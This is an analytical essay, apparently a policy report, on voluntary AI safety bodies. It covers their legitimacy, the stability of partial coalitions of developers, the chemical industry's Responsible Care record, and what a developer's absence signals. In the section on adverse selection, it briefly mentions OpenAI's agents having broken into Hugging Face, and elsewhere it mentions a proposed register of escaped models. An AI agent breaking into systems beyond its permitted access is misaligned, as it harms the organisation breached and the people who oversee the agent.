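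In July 2020, Accountable Tech (2020) and other advocacy groups published an open letter to five members of the Facebook Oversight Board, the panel that Facebook set up to review its content decisions. The letter urged them to demand "real authority to act now, or publicly step down". The board had not yet begun its work, and the groups were worried that its members' reputations might help Facebook before the members could constrain the company.

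Three of the groups that campaigned against facial recognition were still members when Access Now left, and they may have found the access worth having. Its resignation therefore does not show what civil society as a whole thought. It does show that having outside members does not settle whether a body has public authority. It also matters how much power those members have over the result and whether they can say publicly that they lost.

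### Voluntary action and the demand for law

A voluntary body that fails to represent the public might also make people less likely to ask for a law. The article *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* describes some scholars' worry that company initiatives crowd out public regulation, and notes that few had studied the effect on voters.

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) examines its title question through experiments on voters, activists and government officials. Some of the activists were affiliates of the Audubon Society, an American bird conservation organisation, and 2,374 of them completed the survey. The others had signed a climate petition. The researchers emailed 10,710 signers, and 1,722 clicked through.

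The experiments covered six environmental disputes: bluefin tuna, fuel efficiency, genetically modified food, insecticides, plastic packaging and wind turbines. The *Supporting Information for Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018) gives the exact questions. On packaging, for example, respondents read arguments for and against a government ban on plastic containers for prepackaged food and drink, then stated their view. Next, they were asked to imagine that all manufacturers voluntarily used containers with a certain amount of recycled content, and to say again whether the government should ban plastic containers. In another version, half of the manufacturers did this and the rest did nothing. The researchers also set the recycled content at either 70%, far above normal practice, or 30%, which some companies had already promised.

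Modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to want strict regulation, and the effect was strongest when the whole industry took part. Malhotra (2019) later gave results from simulations based on the research:

| What companies do voluntarily | Share of simulated cases in which the side favouring regulation prevails |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% |
| All companies take a weak step | 16% |
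| All companies take a strong step | 4% |

These percentages describe who would win, not how many people changed their minds, so a moderate shift in opinion could produce a large change in the outcome. The weak step still produced a fall of 52 percentage points, about four-fifths of the 64-point fall from the strong step. Malhotra concluded that people care more about how much of an industry takes part than about what the companies do, and that "industry-wide greenwashing may be effective".

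This finding complicates the previous two sections, which treated a missing developer as a weakness to repair. If it carries over to AI, recruiting Meta and xAI would also make SAFA better at replacing the law, even if SAFA had to weaken its rule to recruit them. A developer's absence would have some public value, because it would remind voters that the industry has not solved the problem.

The finding may not carry over fully to AI pledges. The scenarios were hypothetical, and respondents had to assume that companies kept their promises, which the signatories of an AI pledge cannot take for granted. People may also feel differently about cyberattacks than about packaging. The same respondents answered several versions of each question, which could have drawn unusual attention to the difference between half and all, although the researchers ran separate checks for effects of the questionnaire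 itself.

The FMF and the Accord, each with half of the leading developers or fewer, also look more like the scenario in which half of the companies take part. But survey respondents were told plainly that the other half did nothing, and companies seldom say this in their announcements. Someone who reads that "the industry" has agreed on safety tests may assume that every company has. A partial body that calls itself "the industry" could therefore reduce the demand for law by more than its membership would justify. Nobody seems to have tested this, but an experiment would be fairly easy to run.

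Politicians, at least, are still interested in legislating, judging by the bills in Congress and Australia's plans for binding law. Nobody knows what they would have done without the Accord and the Paris Call, but any effect the two had did not stop them from trying.

*Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* notes that companies can sometimes regulate themselves at lower cost, so the public might gain when self-regulation replaces government regulation, if the companies' effort is genuine. Voters would need some way to tell whether it is. Malhotra suggests that third parties should audit companies and tell the public what they find.

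### Are governments ready to do it instead?

Supporters of bodies run by firms can reply that public authority is of little use without staff and access to the models. Britain's AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced AI, but until October 2026, according to CNA, the Trump administration was blocking American laboratories from giving it early access to their models. British voters could not have changed that. At the end of November, after the block had ended, Prime Minister Andy Burnham was still phoning the leaders of Anthropic and Google DeepMind to ask what they were seeing in their own research. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* quotes him as insisting that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public". In the same announcement he asked the companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation by the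 institute.

Burnham's calls show that governments need what developers know, but not that developers should decide how much risk is acceptable. A government can take their evidence and make that decision itself. Governments can also fix a shortage of access. The Trump administration ended the block by reversing its decision, and a legislature can make access compulsory, whereas a voluntary body cannot compel a firm that stays out.

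Law is also slow. Clegg is as critical of the European Union's AI Act as he is of self-regulation, and Constantin reports that he called it a "dog's dinner" built before ChatGPT. (Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told Reuters in October that the Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems.) A voluntary body could revise a test every few months, while amending a statute can take years. This is a good reason to have voluntary rules until a law is in place, provided they do not delay it. Malhotra's results suggest they could. A body can reduce that danger by campaigning for the law that would overrule it, and some developers have come close to this. Fortune reported in July that AI laboratories wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that would hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

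Defenders also point out that voluntary practice sometimes becomes law, as the National Electrical Code has in many American states. The record is weaker in other fields, such as carbon offsets, which let a polluter pay for emission cuts elsewhere. *Blurred Lines* (Green, 2016) found many links between public and private offset systems, but most were weak. Governments generally used the private standards for voluntary purposes, not to decide whether someone had complied with the law.

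When a legislature adopts a private rule, the rule gets its authority from the legislature, so the objection applies only if legislators adopt the text without examining it. In that case, the companies have still made the decision, and the vote has only made it binding.

Elected governments are imperfect representatives too. If an American regulator approves a model that later helps someone attack a Brazilian hospital, the patients had no vote on the regulator. Burnham hopes to agree on international guardrails through the G20, which includes some unelected governments. The scientists' international body would cover more of the people at risk, but voters would have less influence over it. Governments therefore have public authority in varying degrees, but American voters have at least some control over an American regulator, whereas nobody outside the member companies has any over SAFA.

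### What a body may still claim

The objection does not undermine what a body says about its own members. A body does not need the public's authorisation to say "Our members test every model before release", because that statement is only about the members.

The argument also does not refute a claim to speak for the field. If all ten developers belonged to the Council and approved the testing rule, the Council could accurately report that developers consider the rule good practice. That report would not require the agreement of patients or voters, because the field consists of developers, although a profession's idea of good practice may differ from theirs.

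The Council could not legitimately speak for the public even if all ten developers were members. A rule that every developer must follow also determines how much danger everyone else has to live with, and developers cannot accept that danger on other people's behalf. The Council can still recommend the rule to a legislature and cite its members' agreement as evidence that the rule is workable.

The same limit applies to certificates. The Council's members have the expertise to certify that a model gave an attacker usable help in 3 out of 200 tests, because that is a measurement. Certifying that the model is safe enough to release also means deciding that this rate is acceptable to the people an attacker might target.

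## How much a partial coalition can achieve

A body can protect outsiders even if it has no right to speak for them, so SAFA's founders could concede much of the argument about authority and defend SAFA by its results.

Safety work costs money, and every developer benefits when others do it, whether or not it does any itself. A firm that benefits from others' safety work without sharing the cost is a free rider. Economists have long studied how many participants will cooperate when each could free ride instead, and much of that research concerns price cartels and environmental treaties.

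### When a coalition holds together

The incentives in a voluntary safety body are similar to those in a cartel, although a cartel's members cooperate to overcharge their customers. In a cartel, some of the firms in an industry agree to sell less so that the price rises. The firms outside the agreement get the higher price without limiting their own sales, so they earn more than the members do. In *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983) quote the economist George Stigler's remark that the promoter of a merger can expect "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation".

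They call a cartel stable if no member would earn more by leaving and no outsider would earn more by joining. Let M(k) be what each member earns when the cartel has k members, and O(k) what each outsider earns. The two conditions are then:

- M(k) ≥ O(k − 1), so no member gains by leaving
- O(k) ≥ M(k + 1), so no outsider gains by joining

A cartel member thinking of leaving has to compare its current earnings with what it would earn as an outsider afterwards. That would be less than outsiders earn now, because its departure would shrink the cartel and lower the price.

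With a finite number of identical firms, some size of cartel always meets both conditions. The proof starts with a cartel of one and adds firms as long as the next outsider would gain by joining. When no outsider would gain, the cartel is stable, because the last firm to join gained by joining and so would lose by leaving. But the stable size can be small. In the paper's worked example, only a cartel of three is stable, whether the industry has four firms or four hundred.

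In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) studied treaties between countries. No third party can enforce these treaties, so countries must want to keep to them. Both of his models imply that when many countries share a resource, such treaties can do little to improve on what countries would do without them.

The imaginary Council has four of the field's ten developers as members. Suppose the ten are equal and each can adopt a safeguard that costs the adopter 1 and gives every firm, including the adopter, a benefit of 0.3. All firms benefit because fewer disasters mean fewer frightened customers and fewer hasty laws.

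| Firms that adopt | Each adopter gets | Each other firm gets | All ten together get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.7 | 0.3 | 2 |
| 3 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 6 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 10 |
| 10 | 2.0 | – | 20 |

No firm adopts the safeguard alone. Council members decide together and adopt it only if they end up better off than if none of them did. Three members would each give up 1 and get back 0.9, so they would not adopt it, whereas four would each come out 0.2 ahead.

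If one of the four left, the other three would drop the safeguard and the leaver would get nothing, so it stays. (If it expected the others to carry on at a loss, it would leave and get 0.9.) A fifth firm would get 0.5 by joining, but it already gets 1.2 outside. So a Council of four is stable. A Council of one or two that adopts nothing achieves nothing, but it is also stable because no single firm could change the outcome by joining or leaving.

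The four members produce a total gain of 8 out of a possible 20, and the six outsiders collect nine-tenths of that gain. This gives some support for going ahead with only the willing firms, since the field is better off with the Council than without it. But most of the possible gain is lost, and no firm acting alone has a reason to change that.

A more valuable safeguard makes the stable Council smaller. If each adoption gave every firm 0.6 instead of 0.3, two members would be enough to make adoption worthwhile for them, and the Council would stop there, achieving a total gain of 10 out of a possible 50. At 0.15 it would need seven members, who would achieve 70% of a much smaller possible gain. The Council also achieves a smaller share of the possible gain when there are more firms. With a hundred firms and the original figures, it still stops at four members and achieves 4% of what is possible,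 which is a small example of Barrett's result. The number of developers that can build dangerous models is closer to ten than to a hundred, at least for now, so a coalition in AI has better prospects than most treaties.

All these sums leave out benefits to the public. If each adoption also spared people outside the industry a harm worth 3, the Council's four adoptions would be worth 12 to them, more than the whole industry gains. But no firm counts that benefit when deciding whether to join, so a fifth developer would still stay out.

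### A rule that binds only when enough firms have joined

The Council could provide that its rule binds nobody until all ten developers have joined. Treaty negotiators call this a minimum-participation clause. A developer that joins with the rest then gets 2, while one that stays out gets nothing because the rule never takes effect. Each developer therefore does better by joining, so a Council of ten becomes stable. A clause that required eight members would work in a similar way, giving each member 1.4 and each of the two outsiders 2.4, although all ten developers would want to be one of the two outsiders.

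Suppose nine developers have signed and the tenth refuses. If the nine respect the clause, they get nothing. If they delete it and go ahead, they get 1.7 each. The tenth developer can work this out, so it expects 2.7 from refusing and 2 from joining. A second developer can then reason that the other eight would go ahead without the two of them, and so on down to four members, because only then would one more refusal end the arrangement. If members can delete the clause whenever it hurts them, the Council ends up no larger than it would have been without the clause.

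A clause is easier to believe when someone other than the developers controls it. For example, if antitrust authorities allowed a joint delay only when all ten developers took part, nine could not lawfully delay jointly without the tenth, even if they wanted to.

Harstad, in *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*, describes a threat that members of a climate treaty would actually carry out. When a country they expected to join stays away, the others keep cooperating but sign only a short-term agreement, because they expect the missing country at the next talks and do not want to lock themselves into a treaty without it.

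A short agreement hurts the absent country only if it makes the members do less. Harstad shows that this happens when the treaty limits emissions but lets each country decide how much to invest in clean technology. A country with plenty of clean technology can expect the others to ask it for deeper cuts in the next talks, so members put off investing when those talks are close. The absent country then loses the benefit of that investment. The threat of a short agreement is credible because the members would choose one anyway. If the treaty also fixed investment, its length would matter much less and few countries would join.

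For developers, the equivalent might be an agreement that specifies which tests to run but not how much to spend on inventing better ones. Harstad advises against announcing a treaty's duration before countries have committed to joining or staying out, because members need to be able to shorten it. He also suggests that likely members announce a target size for the coalition, because his model has several possible outcomes and expectations help determine which one occurs. The argument depends on the missing countries joining later. Members of SAFA would have to believe that Meta was about to join, and they currently have little reason to.

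OpenAI and Anthropic have also weakened any threat they might make to drop their safeguards if other developers stay out. Both delayed some training in 2026 with no guarantee that their rivals would follow, so a developer that refuses to join SAFA can reasonably expect them to keep some safeguards anyway.

### Unequal firms and lost customers

Some developers have more at stake than others, and this can help a small coalition because a company with a great deal at stake may adopt a safeguard even when others free-ride. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, give the example of Du Pont, which had so much to lose from the chemical industry's bad reputation that it would gain by trying to improve that reputation whatever smaller companies did.

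Firms also differ in how much danger they can prevent. Suppose a safeguard at each of the three largest developers is worth 0.45 to every firm, and one at each of the other seven is worth 0.2. The cost is still 1. The three large developers gain 0.35 each by adopting together, and if one left, the other two would lose by continuing. None of the other seven would want to adopt, since each would pay 1 and get back 0.2. The three members make up 30% of the field but produce 60% of the possible gain, whereas four equal members produced only 40%.

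This is close to the argument for SAFA's three founders. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* similarly argues that climate talks would work better with only the twenty or so largest emitters, and that emissions would still fall if those talks produced two or three competing treaties. In AI, which developers count as large depends on the danger. If the danger is that a model helps someone make a virus, an open-weight developer with few customers could matter as much as OpenAI.

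Competition makes the Council harder to sustain, because outsiders can take members' customers as well as benefit from their efforts, for example by releasing a model while members are still testing theirs. Suppose that in the original case, with ten equal firms, each outsider also takes business worth 0.15 from each member. Four members would lose 0.9 each to the six outsiders, leaving each member with a net loss of 0.7, so the Council of four would fall apart. Five members would also have a net loss. Six would gain 0.2 each, and a Council of six would be stable if the developers could coordinate to form it, but each outsider would gain 2.7.

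So competition raises the number of members a coalition needs to survive. A coalition that starts with three or four may collapse before others join. The public also benefits less when members lose customers, because those customers now use models without the safeguard.

The same reasoning works in the Council's favour if customers prefer tested models. A safeguard that cost 1 but brought its adopter 0.8 in extra sales would have a net cost of 0.2. Each developer would get back 0.3 from its own adoption, which is more than the net cost, so all ten would adopt even without a Council.

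A body can also attract members by asking less of them. Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2022), in *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation*, find that a treaty can keep a large membership if its signatories cooperate only partially. If the Council required a lighter safeguard that cost 0.3 and gave every firm 0.04, the stable Council would have eight members instead of four, but their total gain would be 0.8, a tenth of what the four achieved with the demanding safeguard. Anyone who judged the two bodies by coverage would therefore prefer the one that achieves less.

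### What happened in the chemical industry

These models assume that a firm that joins also adopts the safeguard. Studies of one partial voluntary body, the American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, provide some evidence on whether members do so.

The whole chemical industry's reputation suffered in the 1980s after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. King and Lenox report that the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. People who did not live near a plant hardly distinguished one company from another, so each company stood to gain from the others' good behaviour. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main trade association, created Responsible Care in 1989 and made it a condition of membership.

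The programme had six codes with more than 100 management practices, but it required no particular results. Under the pollution code, for instance, members had to keep reducing waste but could decide by how much. Members assessed their own progress every year. When King and Lenox wrote, the association had not expelled any member for falling short.

Responsible Care covered a small part of the chemical industry or most of it, depending on the measure. In 1990, 130 of the roughly 1,500 firms that King and Lenox studied were members. But those 130 firms owned about a third of the plants, and the trade association's members produced most of the industry's output by volume.

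#### Pollution

King and Lenox used data on toxic chemical emissions that 3,606 American plants reported to a federal register from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and measured how far each plant's emissions were above or below that estimate. They compared the yearly improvement of members and non-members from 1990 on.

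Members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was statistically significant but small, at 0.045 on a scale where yearly improvement has a standard deviation of about 0.4. Members had also started out dirtier than other firms of their kind, so a simple comparison could confuse the programme's effect with existing differences between the firms. King and Lenox therefore ran a second analysis that controls for each firm's fixed characteristics. Members still improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. That analysis depends on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it could easily have missed a real effect in either direction.

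The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. After 1990 the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but only about 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped non-members improve more than members, by drawing attention to the firms that had not joined. If so, a partial body can make a field safer in a way that the coalition model leaves out. But any other change around 1990 that affected the two groups differently could have produced the same pattern.

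Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt more thoroughly with the problem that firms choose whether to join. They studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. They looked for something that makes a firm more likely to join but does not itself change pollution at the plant being studied. An earlier version of the paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey. The pressure might make membership more attractive to Dow, which would put all its plants in the programme, but it would not directly reduce pollution at a Dow plant in Louisiana. If the Louisiana plant's pollution changes when such pressure leads Dow to join, the programme is the likely reason.

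If Dow does not carry cleaner methods from one plant to another, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with an equivalent plant outside the programme. All plants in the sample were cutting pollution by about 4% a year, so the increase cancelled roughly four years of progress.

The published paper's estimate of a 15.1% increase in pollution per unit of output deserves some caution. An earlier version, which used a smaller sample, found no average effect, and only some of its calculations showed an increase, of 7–9%. Neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average, and nor did King and Lenox.

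#### Accidents

The same researchers found evidence of the opposite effect on accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and again allowed for firms' choice to join. Membership reduced accidents by 2.99 a year for every 100 plants, or 69.3%. A simpler method, matching members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, gave a reduction of only 0.66 per 100. Even using that smaller figure, they estimated savings of $180 million a year. For scale, their *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* puts the industry's yearly losses from accidents at $3 billion to $5 billion.

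The two estimates differ by a factor of more than four, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain, but both are reductions. It seems possible that the same programme prevented accidents while doing nothing for pollution. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, so much of the benefit of preventing it goes to the company, whereas most of the benefit of cleaner air goes to the neighbours. In the Council's terms, a member gets most of its 1 back when it adopts an accident safeguard but not when it cuts emissions. None of the studies tests this explanation directly.

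If it is correct, a body of AI developers should be better at preventing accidents that would embarrass its members than at protecting outsiders from slow or untraceable harm.

#### Outside checks

The association changed the programme after the first criticism. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), it replied to King and Lenox that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with third-party verification. From 2005, every member needed outside certification.

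Two later studies examined whether that requirement had an effect. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities over the same period, comparing members with non-members before and after the change, and found no significant effect on accidents.

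A result that is not statistically significant does not prove that certification did nothing. Both studies also measured what certification added to an existing programme, so they do not contradict the finding that membership itself prevented accidents. They do weaken the hope that an auditor will fix a body whose members are not making an effort. An auditor who confirms that a company has a system for reducing waste has not confirmed that it produces less waste. (King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the nuclear operators' institute, which had a government regulator behind it.)

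Responsible Care suggests that the coalition model should count the firms that apply the safeguard, rather than all those that join. A firm that joins the Council but quietly ignores the safeguard is still listed as a member, avoids the cost of 1, and benefits from the others' efforts. If two of the Council's four members did this, coverage measured by membership would still be 40%, but the gain to the field would fall from 8 to 4, and the two honest members would be losing money.

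### How AI companies score

Nobody has done a comparable study of AI developers, but two projects have graded them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments of 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The average was 52% overall and 17% for securing model weights against theft.

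The low security score of 17% is weak evidence that companies leave their model weights unprotected. Developers have their own reasons to prevent theft, but a company that guards its weights well may prefer not to describe how, and the scoring counts only what companies disclose. The score is better evidence that outsiders cannot tell whether companies have kept this promise. All 16 companies had made the commitments, so the study also cannot compare them with companies that had not.

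The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of experts graded nine companies in July 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to information sharing. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), the highest overall grade was Anthropic's C+. In the index's existential safety area, no company did better than a D+ and six of the nine failed.

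The following table sets the results for seven of the companies beside their membership of the FMF and two of the pledges.

| Company | Overall result, July 2026 | FMF | White House 2023 | Seoul 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Fourth place | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | F | No | No | Yes |
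| DeepSeek | F | No | No | No |
| Mistral | F | No | No | Yes |

Members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) took the first four places, and the three companies that failed are all non-members. Signing the Seoul commitments was much less closely related to the results, since two of the three companies that failed, xAI and Mistral, had signed them and only DeepSeek had not.

The index does not show that the FMF makes its members safer. It gives marks for safety frameworks and for sharing information, and the FMF's admission criteria include some of the same things. A company therefore needs some of the qualities that earn a good grade before it can join, so members would probably outscore outsiders even if membership had no effect on safety.

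Members also differ from outsiders in other ways. All of them are American, and most are large or well funded, so they can more easily afford safety teams. A reader who shares Zuckerberg's view of the danger might also object that none of the index's areas covers how widely a company distributes its technology. The scores do not measure how much harm a company has prevented and, as eWeek points out, do not certify how safely its models perform once people are using them.

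The changes in rank since the previous edition do not favour the FMF much. The Future of Life Institute reports that Meta, a member, rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI, a non-member, fell from fourth to seventh. Neither company's membership had changed. The table's neat division between members and non-members therefore did not exist in the previous edition, when xAI ranked above Meta.

Membership has not stopped developers from retreating together either. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. All four belong to the FMF and had promised in Seoul to hold back models that were too risky by their own standards. They might have retreated further without the FMF, but if it had been holding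 its members to a common standard, retreating should have been harder.

To find out whether membership changes anything, researchers would have to follow companies before and after they joined and compare them with similar companies that stayed out. Researchers who studied the chemical industry had thousands of plants, firms that joined in different years, and a register in which members and outsiders had to report the same emissions. The FMF has gained two members since its founding, both on the same day, and AI has no comparable public register of harm. The compulsory record of escaped models that Bengio and other scientists want would be a start, but it would have to cover every developer, because if members alone reported incidents, they would look more dangerous than companies that reported none.

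## What outsiders can infer from an absence

A developer's absence from a safety body rarely shows, on its own, whether the developer is careless or the body is not worth joining. Outsiders may still conclude one or the other, and either could be true, but most of them cannot inspect the developer's models or sit in on the body's meetings to check.

### Membership as a signal

Membership works as a signal if outsiders can infer from it something about a firm that they cannot observe directly. Suppose 200 developers could join a body, and half of them are careful about safety. If 70 of the careful developers and 30 of the careless ones join, 100 developers stay out, of whom 30 are careful. Someone who knows only that a firm is absent should therefore lower their estimate of the chance that it is careful from 50% to 30%.

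Now suppose an obstacle unrelated to safety keeps out half of each group, or 50 careful and 50 careless developers. It might be an open-weight business model, if the rules require members to be able to withdraw a model after release. The other developers decide as before, so 35 careful and 15 careless ones join. That leaves 65 careful and 85 careless developers outside, so the chance that an absent developer is careful rises to 65 in 150, or 43%. Members are as likely to be careful as before, but outsiders can infer less from an absence because many developers are absent for a reason unrelated to safety.

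An outsider can improve on the 43% estimate by finding out whether the obstacle applied to a particular firm. If it did, the firm's absence is no evidence and the chance stays at 50%, but if it did not, the chance falls to 30%. This is why it matters that conveners of AI arrangements rarely say whom they invited.

People also disagree about which obstacles to joining are unrelated to how careful a developer is. The calculation assumes that open-weight developers are, on average, as careful as the others. Someone who thinks publishing a powerful model's weights is reckless would reject that assumption. Zuckerberg might reject it for the opposite reason, since he thinks keeping such a model private is more dangerous.

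Other joining rates give quite different answers:

| Situation | Careful firms that join | Careless firms that join | Chance that a member is careful | Chance that an absent firm is careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 70% | 30% | 70% | 30% |
| Unrelated obstacle keeps out half | 35% | 15% | 70% | 43% |
| Nearly every firm joins | 98% | 80% | 55% | 9% |
| Careless firms need the good name most | 30% | 60% | 33% | 64% |

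When nearly every firm joins, membership reveals little about a firm, but absence can be damning. Potoski and Prakash (2013) make the first point in *Green Clubs*, a review of research on voluntary environmental programmes. They argue that a long membership list helps to advertise a programme, but that universal membership would do little to identify the leaders. A body that wants its members to stand out would therefore aim for a smaller membership than one that wants holdouts to look bad. The FMF and the Accord are too small for absence alone to be damning.

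The inference also depends on what share of developers outsiders assumed were careful to begin with. If 90% of developers were careful and the original joining rates applied, an absent firm would still have a 79% chance of being careful.

The joining rates are invented, and AI has no good measure of carefulness, independent of membership, from which anyone could estimate the real ones.

### When membership can separate careful firms from careless ones

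Joining has to be harder or less attractive for careless firms, or they will join too. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, set out four conditions, following the economist Michael Spence:

- something keeps low performers out, usually rules that are too expensive for them to follow
- high performers gain more from joining than it costs them
- somebody credible, usually an outside auditor, certifies that members keep the rules
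- customers or other outsiders can reward or punish individual firms

The Seoul commitments did badly on the first condition, because each company chose its own risk thresholds, and two signatories later failed the Future of Life Institute's index. The Accord should do better on the third because it requires an external auditor. But it sets no qualifications for the auditor, so a company that hires a lenient one will appear on the same list as a company that hires a strict one.

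Some good firms may also have little reason to join. Potoski and Prakash report that membership is worth more to firms that have no other way to communicate the same message. For example, more exporters in developing countries have adopted an international environmental standard when it was common among their foreign customers. By the same reasoning, a little-known Chinese developer might gain more from joining an international safety body than Google would, if the body admitted it. Google might stay out because its customers already trust it.

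A firm may also stay out because it prefers a rival club. In forestry, environmental groups sponsored the Forest Stewardship Council, and the industry responded with its own Sustainable Forestry Initiative, which the environmental groups condemned as too weak. What outsiders can infer from a timber company's absence from the first programme depends on whether it has joined the second. Similarly, Google and Meta were absent from the Paris Call but had signed the Accord.

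### An absence can count for or against the body

Suppose people think a new body is equally likely to be useful, meaning that its tests catch dangerous models, or useless. Careful developers join 80% of useful bodies and 40% of useless ones. Careless developers join only 30% of useful bodies, because the tests might stop their releases, but 70% of useless ones, because joining improves their reputation and requires little of them.

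Whether an absence counts for or against the body depends on the developer's reputation. The chance that the body is useful falls from 50% to 25% if a developer known to be careful stays out, but rises to 70% if the developer is known to be careless.

So an outsider must already know something about either the firm or the body to judge the other by the firm's absence. This probably explains much of the disagreement about Meta's opposition to the standards body that Hassabis proposed. People who trust Meta can take the opposition as a mark against the plan, and people who distrust Meta can take it as a sign that the plan might have worked. Both conclusions are reasonable given what each group already believes, so hearing again that Meta objected should not bring them any closer. The content of Meta's objections might bring them closer, as might evidence of how it treats its own models.

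### Clubs that attract the firms with most to hide

The last row of the table describes adverse selection, the tendency of a club with weak checks to attract the firms that most need its good name. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) explains this by treating membership as a kind of insurance. A company taken to court can point out that it followed the same management practices as its competitors, so even a firm with a poor record can argue that it was not wilfully negligent. The firms most likely to need that protection value it most, and they will join if nobody screens applicants.

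King and Lenox found that members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, generally polluted more than comparable firms outside it, although a few large, cleaner firms also joined. In the early 1990s, a chemical company's absence from the programme was therefore, if anything, weak evidence that it polluted less.

Lenox sorts firms by whether they join and whether they do the work. Leaders join and do the work, laggards join but don't do it, loners do it without joining, and free riders do neither. An outsider who sees only the membership list can't tell leaders from laggards, or loners from free riders. In the chemical industry, the free riders tended to be small firms or firms that made few chemicals, and Lenox suspects that outsiders did not much mind their absence.

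In 2003 Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four programmes run by trade associations and concluded that explicit penalties for breaking the rules prevented adverse selection. A firm that wants only the reputation of membership has less reason to join if the association may expel it, since a public expulsion would make it look worse than if it had never applied. Four programmes in different industries are a small sample, and they differed in more than their penalties. But the conclusion fits several studies, cited by Barnett and King, of environmental programmes in which members performed no better than non-members and did not improve faster.

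The same incentive exists in AI. By September 2026, two months after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI was planning SAFA with Google and Anthropic. It had reason to repair its reputation as well as to reduce the danger, and it could sincerely want to do both. OpenAI's membership would reassure outsiders more if SAFA could expel the company.

### Share prices after chemical accidents

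Barnett and King measured one effect of membership on how outsiders see firms. They examined whether an accident at one chemical company hurt the others, and whether Responsible Care changed that.

Firms in one industry often share a reputation because outsiders cannot tell them apart. Barnett and King mention an older study of car recalls in which, when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors' shares lost more than the recalling company's. For their own study, they collected 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 that hurt or killed at least one person, leaving out the Bhopal disaster as too extreme. Using a sample of 735 firms with chemical operations, they then calculated how far other companies' share prices moved from their expected values in the five days after each accident.

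| Period | Average loss at other firms in the same line of business |
|---|---|
| Before the Bhopal disaster (1980–84) | about 0.3% |
| Between Bhopal and Responsible Care (1985–89) | about 1.1% |
| After Responsible Care began (1990–2000) | negligible |

The 1.1% loss for innocent firms after Bhopal was nearly as large as the average loss for the company responsible for an accident, which was about 1.4% over the whole period.

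When another company had an accident, the shares of Responsible Care members did no better than those of non-members. Investors apparently didn't use membership to judge which companies were safe, and non-members suffered no measurable penalty for staying out.

The programme did reduce the damage members caused other companies. Before it existed, accidents at members of the trade association hurt other companies about 0.8 percentage points more than accidents elsewhere. That extra harm disappeared once the programme began, and non-members benefited as much as members.

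Barnett and King think openness explains the result. Members gave thousands of plant tours and coordinated their responses to accidents, so investors may have learned less that was new and alarming from each accident. A city manager who had toured an Exxon plant said he no longer had his earlier fears, though he still expected accidents. The calm may also have been partly justified, since Finger and Gamper-Rabindran later found that membership reduced accidents.

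The study cannot establish that Responsible Care was the cause. Something else may have changed around 1990, although Barnett and King checked whether investors were forgetting Bhopal and found no significant sign of it. Their models also explained only 1–2% of the movement in share prices, though that is normal for data of this kind. And investors care about future profits, so a falling share price might mean that they expect stricter regulation, even if they trust the company as much as before.

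If AI works the same way, an accident at either OpenAI or xAI would have consequences for both companies, even though only OpenAI belongs to the FMF.

### Inspectors and shoppers

Officials can react more strongly to an absence than investors do. In the 33/50 programme, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by a third and then by half. The head of the agency invited the target firms by letter, so staying out was a choice. The EPA promised no preferential treatment to participants. But according to a study that Potoski and Prakash cite, inspection rates rose by 8% for firms that stayed out and fell by 6.6% for firms that took part.

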